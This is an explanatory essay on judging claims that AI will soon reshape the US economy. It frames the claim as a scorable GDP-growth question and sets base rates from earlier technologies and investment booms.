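# Judging Whether AI Will Soon Reshape the Whole Economy: Market Expectations as a Forecasting Problem

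## What is being claimed about AI and the economy

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people normally need judgment or training, such as translating, programming or reading a medical scan. The current debate about its economic effects began when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Some economists and computer scientists expect AI to spread slowly, over decades, much as electricity did. Others, many of them at the companies that build it, expect it to raise economic growth far above any rate on record within about ten years. Governments setting budgets and students choosing careers have to guess who is right.

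At the end of 2026, companies in the United States are spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and the computers inside them, Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. That is roughly 2½ percent of everything the country produces. Use of AI is also rising fast, yet most economists who look for its effects in national statistics find little. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, judge the effects on productivity and jobs to be small so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks a small productivity gain has begun but says it is hard to see.

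### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the finished goods and services produced within a country in a year. A computer that an American firm buys from abroad adds nothing to US GDP, because statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import. This explains much of the puzzle. Furman assumed that imports made up three-quarters of the extra data center spending and used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

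Real GDP growth is the yearly rise in GDP after removing price changes. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) starts from the fact that output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Small differences in the growth rate matter a great deal because growth compounds. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2 percent, in 15 years at 4.7 percent, and in five years at 15 percent. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, therefore advise people to decide first how much richer they expect a country to be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate. For example, a country that grew 16.6 percent a year would be ten times as rich after 15 years.

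Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, rises when people get more equipment or find better ways of using what they have. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain, covers only the second kind of gain. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports a calculation by Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, that US labor productivity grew in 2024 and 2025 without any contribution from TFP. The distinction matters for AI because data centers are capital, so building them can raise measured output per hour before anyone has learned to do anything better.

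A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Carollo and colleagues think AI appears to have these features, and they expect it to have large and lasting effects on productivity. Classifying AI this way does not establish how soon those effects will arrive.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that "AI is transforming the economy" can mean that firms selling AI are growing fast, that some industries using AI are changing, or that the whole economy is about to change. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

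AI companies' revenue is clearly growing. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had a combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. But the US economy produces about $31 trillion a year, so the two companies' sales equal about 0.3 percent of that. Even this overstates their importance to the US economy, because some customers are abroad and others have only shifted spending from other software. Sales could triple while GDP kept growing at 2 percent. Todd, who thinks almost everyone has underestimated AI, agrees that it has had no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

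Programming is the clearest case of an industry that AI has changed. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. The rest of the economy can still carry on much as before. If an industry making up 2 percent of GDP doubles its output in five years and nothing else changes, GDP ends up 2 percent higher. That is about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, well within the ordinary range. The internet spread to nearly all office work, yet Narayanan, in his *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank, counts its effect on productivity as small. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, credits the internet with part of the productivity boom of the late 1990s, though he describes that boom as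 temporary.

Anthropic's economists have modeled how AI could affect the whole economy. Their model, which readers can adjust in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, treats every job as a bundle of tasks that AI may take over, assist with or leave alone. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the resulting paths for US GDP, which start from about $31 trillion in January 2026. The growth rates below are calculated from those totals.

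| Scenario | US GDP in January 2030 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $33.56 trillion | 2.0% |
| Modest | $34.10 trillion | 2.4% |
| Substantial | $36.34 trillion | 4.1% |
| Extreme | $44.44 trillion | 9.4% |

*Anthropic推演AI到2030年三种经济情景* (东方财富网, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which growth accelerates to 15 percent a year. The modest scenario would be hard to tell from a run of good years, even though AI companies could be booming and programming could have changed radically since 2020.

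### Two views of the pace

The gradual diffusion view is that AI will spread sector by sector over decades, with modest yearly gains in growth. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, the adoption of those products by people and firms, and the slower adjustment of organizations, laws and habits, which they call diffusion. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Their strongest argument is that many of these limits lie outside the AI systems, so a more capable model does not remove them. Air traffic control, one of their examples, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing are plain. Interest in the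 essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor objected in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that a weak release was no evidence for their view and a breakthrough would be no evidence against it, which many readers had missed. They also wrote there that the argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan is more guarded in the latest version, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he says the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as self-improving AI, though he doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

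The rapid transformation view is that AI will raise growth across the whole economy far above past rates within about a decade. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the coming years, predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Leaders and staff of AI companies make similar claims. Amodei has said that growth could reach 10 to 15 percent a year, and Moll and Imas also quote an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The strongest argument for this view is a feedback loop. Normally each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many people to work with it. If machines can also supply the labor, that limit weakens, and output can be invested in more machines, which produce more output. AI that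 does research would add a second loop by improving the technology itself. Moll and Imas, who doubt that any of this will happen soon, show that a textbook growth model produces such an explosion from ordinary-looking numbers. Members of the AI 2027 team think the research loop has already started. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. It put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. That is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and a separate argument is needed to get from there to GDP.

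Much of the disagreement is over that step. In *AI 2027* a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on repeated contact with real use, a contrast that Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* draws out. Many economists accept the fast progress but doubt the fast growth. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth would require quick, economy-wide automation, continued spending on what it produces, investment by firms, no cyberattacks that destroy the gains, and explosive gains from automated research, all at once. Jones points to weak links, which are essential tasks that limit total output even when other tasks become cheap.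 Desktop computers give people 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. He still thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will eventually speed up growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents the delay as the main lesson of his essay.

The two camps do agree on a fair amount, and in 2025 they began work on a joint statement.

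### Why a market boom makes forecasting harder

A share price is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so the high prices people cite as evidence during a boom can reflect a small chance of a very large gain. Suppose investors give an AI company a 5 percent chance of becoming worth $20 trillion and a 95 percent chance of being worth $200 billion. Ignoring interest and risk, a fair price for the company today is about $1.2 trillion, even though these investors think the larger outcome very unlikely. In a conversation that Krugman (2026) published in *bubbel trubbel*, Furman said that Anthropic's valuation does not require a high probability that it takes over everything.

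The boom also raises GDP, one of the statistics people use to check it. In Furman's simulation, the data center buildout alone has a 0.3 percent effect on GDP, and adding the rise in share prices doubles that to 0.6 percent, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. This increase comes from higher spending, so it would be a mistake to read it as evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

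The forecasters also have interests of their own. Amodei sells AI, Lifland and colleagues are campaigning for a pause in its development, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book. These interests are a reason to check their forecasts, but not a good reason to dismiss them. When Todd scored predictions against 18 months of progress, the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred. But he mostly scored predictions about test results and revenue, where AI executives have inside knowledge. They have no such advantage in predicting how quickly hospitals or building firms will change.

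Forecasts also tend to get stronger as people repeat them. Anthropic's economists wrote that their scenarios were not forecasts and that they attached no probabilities to them, according to 东方财富网, a Chinese financial site. Five weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026), a report on a talk by an Anthropic co-founder, opened by describing a model "projecting" that US output could approach $44 trillion, the figure from the extreme scenario. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, also added an AI productivity gain to its baseline for the first time. The think tank CSIS worries about this step in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

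When share prices fall, people make the opposite mistake and take the drop as a refutation of the claim that AI will reshape the economy. On July 23, 2026, seven large American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value in a day. Alphabet and Tesla had just reported strong revenue growth but negative free cash flow, meaning that more cash was going out than coming in. Those results matter for whether the spending will pay off for shareholders, but they have little bearing on whether AI will make lawyers or warehouses more productive. The standard precedent is the dot-com crash, after which the internet kept spreading.

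### What "inflated expectations" means

An expectation is inflated when it is higher than the evidence available at the time supports, whether or not the event later happens. For example, if the evidence supports a 20 percent chance, someone who gives the event a 60 percent chance has an inflated expectation even if it happens.

Forecasts of AI progress can be too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own team's scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

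Claims about AI can exaggerate the size of its effects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. AI does now read X-rays and CT scans, but Mihov told 冯 that hospitals want more radiologists because each of them can get through far more images with its help.

Claims about AI can also overstate how much the companies building it will profit. Krugman recalls that in the dot-com years the technology really was big, but the companies that spent the most on it captured little of the gain. Furman sees how that could happen again, since customers can switch chatbots with almost no trouble and an older, cheaper model will do for most purposes. AI could then enrich the firms that use it while the firms that built it struggle to earn back what they spent.

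Expectations about new technology are sometimes too low. *AI 2027* predicted faster change than occurred on most measures, but it had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Krugman predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 the internet would prove to have mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine. Furman called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when it was making fewer than 100,000 cars a year and the stock market valued it above Ford and General Motors. The shares have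 since risen by about 2,000 percent, and Furman says that no collapse now could make his call correct.

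## Turning the claim into a question that can be scored

The claim "AI will transform the economy within a few years" cannot be proved wrong, because it leaves open what counts as a transformation and when the few years end. Wording also changes the answers people give. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. To be checkable, the claim has to name an economy, a quantity, a threshold, a date and the published figure that will settle it.

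### The running question

The question is about the US economy, because much of the AI spending takes place there and US statistics come out quickly. World GDP would be a fuller test, but it comes out late and combines national figures of very uneven quality. The drawback of using one country is that the US could grow by selling AI to countries whose own output had hardly changed.

The question is about real GDP and doesn't mention AI, because no agency publishes the share of growth that AI caused. If the answer is yes, people may still argue about whether AI caused the growth, but they will agree that it happened.

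The threshold is 5 percent growth a year, more than twice the average of 2.33 percent that BEA (2026) reports for 1997 to 2024. BEA is the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the government agency that compiles GDP. Annual growth during the internet boom peaked at 4.8 percent in 1999 (DBnomics, *Gross domestic product (line 1)*), so a repeat of that boom would fall just short of the threshold. A threshold of 10 percent would be closer to what Amodei has talked about, but it would not distinguish an economy that AI had left unchanged from one whose growth AI had doubled.

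Growth must reach the threshold in two consecutive years, because one fast year can be a rebound from a slump. GDP fell by 2.1 percent in 2020 and rose by 6.2 percent in 2021, so a one-year rule would have counted 2021 as a transformation, even though growth over the two years averaged about 2 percent a year. A deep enough slump could still lead to two fast years of recovery, and a forecaster should leave a little probability for that.

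Calendar years are better than quarters for a similar reason. Quarterly growth ran at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in early 2025, 4 percent in the next quarter, 0.2 percent at the end of that year and 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). At an annual rate of 4.3 percent, output grew by about 1.1 percent in those three months.

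The deadline is the end of 2031. Growth in the first three quarters of 2026 was too slow for that year to reach 5 percent, so the possible pairs of years run from 2027–28 to 2030–31. Five years is short enough for people to remember who predicted what. But it is also shorter than the "about a decade" of the rapid transformation view, so a "no" in 2032 would weaken that view without refuting it, because growth could still take off in 2033.

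The question also has to name a particular version of the figure, because BEA keeps revising it. BEA's first estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 percent, and a month later its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised that to 4.3 percent. Annual figures move less, but FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026), a series on the St. Louis Fed's data site, showed 2025 growth of 2.2 percent in February and 2.1 percent in March, a change that could decide a close case. Each fall BEA also revises about five years of data, so without a cutoff the answer for 2031 could still change in 2036. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), for example, announced revisions back to the start of 2021, including a new way of measuring consumer software prices.

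With these choices made, the running question is:

*Will US real GDP grow by at least 5 percent in each of two consecutive calendar years by the end of 2031, as printed in BEA's third estimate of GDP for the fourth quarter of the second year?*

The third estimate normally comes out in late March. The question specifies the release rather than a date because a government shutdown delayed a GDP report due on January 29, 2026 (BEA, 2026).

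### A companion question for software

AI could remake programming and leave the rest of the economy growing at its usual pace, so software needs a question of its own:

*Will output per hour at US software publishers rise by at least 10 percent in each of two consecutive calendar years from 2026 to 2031, as printed in the first Bureau of Labor Statistics release to cover the second year?*

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the agency that measures employment and productivity, reports in *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) that software publishers' output per hour rose 12.9 percent in 2025, after rising 4.0 percent in 2024. The question starts in 2026 so that forecasters get no credit for numbers already known.

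Ten percent is harder to reach than it may look next to the industry's average gain of 9.7 percent a year since 1987. Early years such as 1988, when the increase was 62.8 percent, raise that average a lot. The last two consecutive years with gains above 10 percent were 2003 and 2004, according to the table in FRED's *Labor Productivity for Information* (2026).

This series is much less reliable than GDP. In June 2026 it showed the industry's productivity growing 0.5 percent in 2023, but by the end of August FRED showed 6.9 percent. BLS also stopped publishing several productivity measures for accounting firms in August because its source data had changed. If BLS stops publishing the software series too, the question should be void, since any substitute people choose afterwards will favor somebody.

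The series covers an industry of about 655,000 people and leaves out programmers who work for banks or hospitals. It can also rise for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. A publisher that rents AI services to do work its staff used to do will report more output per hour, even if the services cost as much as the wages did.

A yes for software and a no for the whole economy would fit the gradual diffusion view well. Two yes answers would make the rapid view much more credible. A yes for the economy and a no for software would be strange, and would suggest that something other than AI caused the growth.

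### Four outcomes instead of two

The possible outcomes are better divided into four bands of average real GDP growth over the five years from 2027 to 2031, because a yes/no question leaves out most of what a forecaster believes.

| Outcome | Average growth per year | Compared with a 2% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Little effect | Below 2.2% | Less than 0.2 points extra |
| Ordinary general-purpose-technology gain | 2.2% to just under 3% | 0.2 to 1 point extra |
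| Large gain | 3% to just under 20% | 1 to 18 points extra |
| Explosive growth | 20% or more | At least ten times the baseline |

The baseline is the typical medium-run forecast of government agencies and private forecasters, as reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The paper's review of earlier research also helps to place the lower boundaries. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which is in the lowest band. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points, which is mostly in the band for ordinary gains but extends into the next. The line for explosive growth follows a common definition of transformative AI, a tenfold acceleration in economic growth (Sarma and colleagues).

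The bands describe growth but not its cause. US growth averaged about 2.6 percent from 2022 to 2025, which is in the second band, and few economists would credit much of that to AI. GDP alone will rarely distinguish between the two lowest bands.

The running question does not distinguish between outcomes in the middle of this range. Suppose one forecaster is nearly sure that AI will have little effect, while another expects growth of about 4 percent a year. Both might give the running question a 3 percent chance. Yet starting from today's $31 trillion economy, five years of 4 percent growth would leave annual output about $3.5 trillion higher than five years of 2 percent growth. That difference would affect budgets, pensions and wages, but the forecasters' answers to the running question would not reveal their disagreement. A forecaster should therefore give a probability for each band as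 well as for the running question.

### Splitting the forecast into capability and effect

Karger and colleagues point out that any forecast of AI's economic impact combines two forecasts, one of what AI systems will be able to do and one of how far they will spread through the economy. Sarma and colleagues illustrate the confusion that follows when people don't separate the two. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

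The remedy is to estimate the two parts separately. For the running question, a suitable capability would be AI that can do nearly all office work as cheaply and reliably as people do. It should exist by the end of 2029, because anything later would probably miss 2030–31, the last pair of years that counts. The forecast is then:

chance of the growth = (chance of the capability × chance of the growth if the capability arrives) + (chance of no capability × chance of the growth without it)

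Suppose, purely for illustration, that the capability has a 40 percent chance of arriving in time. If it does, the growth has a 10 percent chance of occurring. If it does not, the chance is 1 percent, mainly from an ordinary boom or a rebound. The overall probability of the growth is then 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.046, or just under 5 percent.

A critic who is sure that AI is advancing faster might put the probability of the capability at 80 percent, which raises the answer to about 8 percent. Another might accept the original 40 percent but think businesses would adopt such a system at once, and so put the probability of the growth at 50 percent if the capability arrives. That raises the answer to about 21 percent. With these numbers, the answer depends much less on views about AI progress than on views about how the economy would respond to it.

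The split also helps a reader sort new evidence. An impressive new model is evidence about the chance of the capability, but it provides little information about how quickly insurers would reorganize around it. People who quote Lifland and colleagues' estimate for white-collar automation as a forecast of growth are implicitly assuming a 100 percent chance that growth would follow.

Researchers disagree about which part divides the experts. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) think published growth forecasts differ so much largely because AI researchers expect human-level AI and most economists do not. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI. Their evidence is more direct, because they asked the same people about both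 parts, whereas O'Neill and colleagues compared studies that started from different assumptions.

### What each measure misses

GDP leaves out most of the value of free services. Someone who gets advice from a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $200 for it is better off, but GDP is $200 lower unless somebody spends the money on something else. Estevão (2026) explains in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* that GDP also misses much of the investment in AI itself, because companies often book the cost of training a model as a running expense. He argues that GDP overstates AI's immediate contribution, because it counts huge capital outlays, and understates its wider effect. The overstatement is smaller than the outlays suggest, because many of the chips are imported and imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated.

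Labor productivity is closer to what people mean when they say that AI makes work more efficient. But extra equipment also raises it, so imported chips increase it once they are running. Productivity can also rise because workers lose hours, even if the economy doesn't grow. If AI led firms to cut hours by 10 percent and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by 11 percent.

TFP is the best measure in principle because it excludes growth that comes from extra equipment. But it is calculated as what remains after statisticians subtract their estimates of labor and capital, so it also includes their errors. BEA attributes 1.10 points of the average 2.33 percent growth since 1997 to capital, 0.58 to labor and 0.65 to TFP, so even a modest error in the capital figure would have a large effect on the TFP figure. Mihov found no TFP contribution to recent productivity growth, whereas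 BLS (2026) gave a preliminary TFP increase of 0.8 percent for 2025. Because estimates can differ this much, the answer to a question scored on TFP would be disputed for years.

Employment is easy to count but hard to interpret, because recessions, aging and immigration also affect it. AI can also raise demand for the people it helps, as it seems to have done for radiologists. The share of tasks done by AI is the most direct measure, but no official data series exists, and the share depends on how one divides work into tasks. AI could do 90 percent of the tasks in an office and save very little time if the remaining 10 percent took up most of the day.

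Real GDP is the least bad measure for the running question. People who hold the rapid view state their predictions in terms of GDP, and its main flaws would have to be enormous to hide growth of 5 percent.

### Scoring the answer

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. For a forecaster who gives the running question 10 percent:

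- If the growth does not happen, the score is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01.
- If the growth happens, the score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 10 percent can expect an average score of 0.09 by saying so. Saying 30 percent to sound bold would worsen the expected score to 0.13, and saying zero to sound sensible would worsen it to 0.10.

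The Brier score barely distinguishes between probabilities near 0 or near 1, which matters for a rare event like explosive growth. If the event happened, a forecaster who had said 1 percent would score 0.98 and one who had said 0.1 percent would score 0.998, almost the same, although the first had thought it ten times as likely. The logarithmic score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, would be 4.6 for the first and 6.9 for the second. It suits questions about rare events better, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and is wrong.

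One question cannot show who forecasts well. If the answer is no, a forecast of 1 percent will score better than a forecast of 10 percent, even though 10 percent may have been the wiser judgment. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters can help by adding smaller questions that resolve sooner, such as whether growth in 2027 will reach 3 percent, and by scoring their forecasts across all the questions.

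### Common faults

The most common fault is moving the threshold. Someone predicts a surge in growth and, when it does not come, says the claim was only about programming. Skeptics do the same when they say AI will never manage some task and then, once it does, say the task was never important. Writing down the question with a date prevents both.

A claim without a date cannot be proved wrong. No published statistic could contradict "AI will eventually transform the economy," and none could contradict "diffusion takes decades" for at least the next ten years. Narayanan's claim, which holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, has a similar weakness until he specifies what would count as a discontinuity.

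The flaw most specific to the present boom is a threshold that investment alone could meet. BEA publishes a widely used measure of demand, real final sales to private domestic purchasers, which adds consumer spending to private fixed investment and does not subtract imports. It grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at 4.3 percent. If a question asked whether this measure would grow by at least 5 percent, the answer could be yes because companies were importing chips, even if no one had found a use for them.

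The running question is much harder to satisfy through data center spending alone. Lifting growth from 2 to 5 percent takes about $930 billion of extra domestic output in a year. If three-quarters of data center spending goes on imports, as Furman assumes, and knock-on effects are ignored, that spending would have to rise from $840 billion to about $4.6 trillion in one year and to more than $8 trillion in the next. The required increase would be smaller if the US made most of its own chips, because less of the spending would go on imports. As a rough check, FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product Excluding Final Sales of Computers* (2026) showed growth of 2.1 percent in 2025, the same as for GDP as a whole, although it still includes the buildings that house the computers.

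## Setting a starting probability from earlier technologies and booms

A forecaster can put a rough probability on the running question before looking at any evidence about AI, by counting how often similar things have happened. That frequency is the base rate, and the set of past cases it comes from is the reference class. Ordinary years of US growth, earlier technologies and earlier investment booms are all arguably comparable with AI, but they give different base rates.

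### How often the event has happened

The official figures cover the 79 years from 1947 to 2025 (DBnomics reproduces them up to 2024, and FRED extends them to 2025). Growth reached 5 percent in 14 of those years, but in consecutive years only three times, in 1950–51 (8.7 and 8.0 percent), 1964–66 (5.8, 6.5 and 6.6 percent) and 1972–73 (5.3 and 5.6 percent).

The running question covers five years, 2027 to 2031, so the fair comparison is with other five-year spans. The table counts one span for each possible starting year.

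| Years counted | Five-year spans | Spans containing the event | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–2025 | 92 | 26 | 28% |
| 1947–2025 | 75 | 13 | 17% |
| 1974–2025 | 48 | 0 | 0% |

The 28 percent comes mostly from the recovery from the Great Depression and the mobilization for the Second World War, when output grew by 17 percent or more three years in a row. The country then had millions of idle workers and a government buying weapons as fast as factories could make them.

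Even 17 percent is too high for today, because all three postwar episodes came before 1974. The US population grew by about 1.7 percent a year in the 1950s but by well under 1 percent a year over the past decade, so extra workers now add less to output growth. The probability should also be lower because part of US growth since the 1950s came from rising education and a rising share of resources going into research, and neither can rise forever (Jones 2023, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*).

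Zero is too low, since an event that has not happened in 50 years can still happen. The 48 spans since 1974 overlap and amount to only about ten separate ones. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to those ten, which gives 1 in 12, or 8 percent. This estimate is generous because the rule assumes that the forecaster knows nothing else about the economy.

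A better estimate uses the frequency of single fast years. Growth reached 5 percent in four of the 52 years since 1974 (1976, 1978, 1984 and 2021), or 7.7 percent. If years were independent, two fast years in a row would occur in about 2 percent of five-year spans. Since 1985 only 2021 qualifies, and counting from then would lower the figure to about 0.2 percent. Two percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that ordinary causes, including a rebound from a deep slump, would produce two fast years in a row within five years.

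### How long earlier technologies took

The next reference class is general-purpose technologies. Three of them have good enough records to compare.

| Technology | First use | Spread | First visible gain | Size of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in US factories | About 1884 | Under 5% of power for machinery in 1899, just over half in 1919, nearly 80% in 1929 | 1920s | TFP growth in manufacturing went from under 1% a year to over 5% |
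| Computers | Early 1950s | 0.56% of the services of business equipment in 1979, 18.4% in 1992 | Mid-1990s | Growth in output per hour went from about 1.5% a year to about 3% until 2004 |
| Internet | 1969 for researchers, early 1990s for the public | About 150 million US users by the end of 2000 | Late 1990s | Part of the same rise as for computers |

The early date for electricity comes from Devine (1983), a history of the switch from steam. New York and London had power stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to an article on History News Network. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made this example famous in a 1990 paper. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an interactive retelling of the paper, opens with the remark that prompted it, written by the economist Robert Solow in 1987, that people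 could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the paper, David told economists puzzled by this that the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, was a close precedent.

Electricity eventually brought very large productivity gains, but they were concentrated in manufacturing. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that over the 1920s TFP rose 76 percent in manufacturing, where growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. TFP rose 14 percent in farming and 22 percent in the whole private economy, or about 2 percent a year. If TFP had added 2 points a year to growth since 1997 instead of the 0.65 that BEA reports, with the contributions of labor and capital unchanged, growth would have averaged about 3.7 percent. So a repeat of the best decade on record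 for a new technology would probably fall short of the 5 percent threshold.

The computer and internet boom came closer, because investment and hiring were also growing quickly. GDP growth stayed above 4 percent from 1997 to 2000 but never reached 5 percent.

### Why the gains came late

A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Machines had to stand where the shafts ran, so owners stacked their factories on several floors around the engine. Most early buyers of electric motors kept this layout, using each motor to turn a section of shaft for a group of machines, and gained little beyond some fuel savings.

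The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order the work moved. Factories became single-story buildings with lighter walls. Materials passed through them faster, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. Few owners did this before the 1920s, since it meant replacing plants that still worked. Electricity from central power stations also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, when utilities were no longer regulated by individual towns and built regional networks.

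David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the productivity growth in American manufacturing. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and in the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before. That gave manufacturers a strong reason to use labor better. American high schools were also producing workers who could keep learning new routines. Britain, where these conditions were weaker, electrified its factories quickly once it started and had caught up with the United States by the late 1930s. Yet TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6 to 1.9 percent a year, less than half the American gain.

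Firms had to make similar changes to benefit from computers. Typing the old forms on a screen was like using an electric motor to turn a factory's old drive shafts. Economists call the resulting dip and later rise in measured productivity the productivity J-curve.

### Two percent for 150 years

US output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Electric lighting, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time (Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist), but none of them permanently raised the growth rate. For the answer to the running question to be yes, with the population growing by half a percent to 1 percent a year, output per person would have to grow by more than 4 percent a year for two years, at least twice the historical rate.

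The record has two possible explanations. One is that new technologies matter less to the whole economy than to the industries they change. Jones raises the other, that growth would have slowed without great inventions. Steady progress can take increasing effort, as it did with computer chips, which needed 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the 1970s to keep improving at their usual rate. If Jones's explanation is right, AI could matter a great deal and growth could still be 2 percent, because without AI it would have been lower. We would then learn little about AI's importance from a "no" on the running question.

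David and Wright see more of a break than Jones does. They think the new factories of the 1920s in many respects launched the high growth that lasted into the 1970s, a period that includes all three postwar episodes. On their account, a technology can lift growth for decades, though in this case the lift took about 35 years to start.

### What earlier investment booms led to

The scale of AI spending suggests a different class of precedents, in which investors put enormous sums into building a new technology. British railways are the best documented. In 1846 Parliament passed 263 acts authorizing 9,500 miles of new lines, but companies never built about a third of that mileage. An index of railway shares fell 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) argues that trustworthy figures available at the time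 showed that demand for the lines would be too low.

Railway spending in the booms of the 1840s and 1860s totaled 15 to 20 percent of GDP, according to Odlyzko. At 2½ percent of GDP a year, US data center spending would take six to eight years to reach that total.

Britain's railways kept growing after the crash. They had 2,240 miles of line in service in 1844, about 10,000 by the early 1860s and about 15,000 by the end of that decade. The boom of the 1830s paid off for investors, and Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, offers it as a counterexample to the usual warning that speculative booms always end badly. So a boom is weak evidence about whether investors will gain or lose. It is also weak evidence about economic growth, because a country can build railways for years before most firms find new ways to use them.

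People also tend to remember the booms whose technology survived. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, describe technologies that looked just as promising but never got past a marginal role, such as the videophone and ISDN, a digital telephone service. A fair reference class would include them, though AI already has too many users to end up as marginal as the videophone.

### The internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

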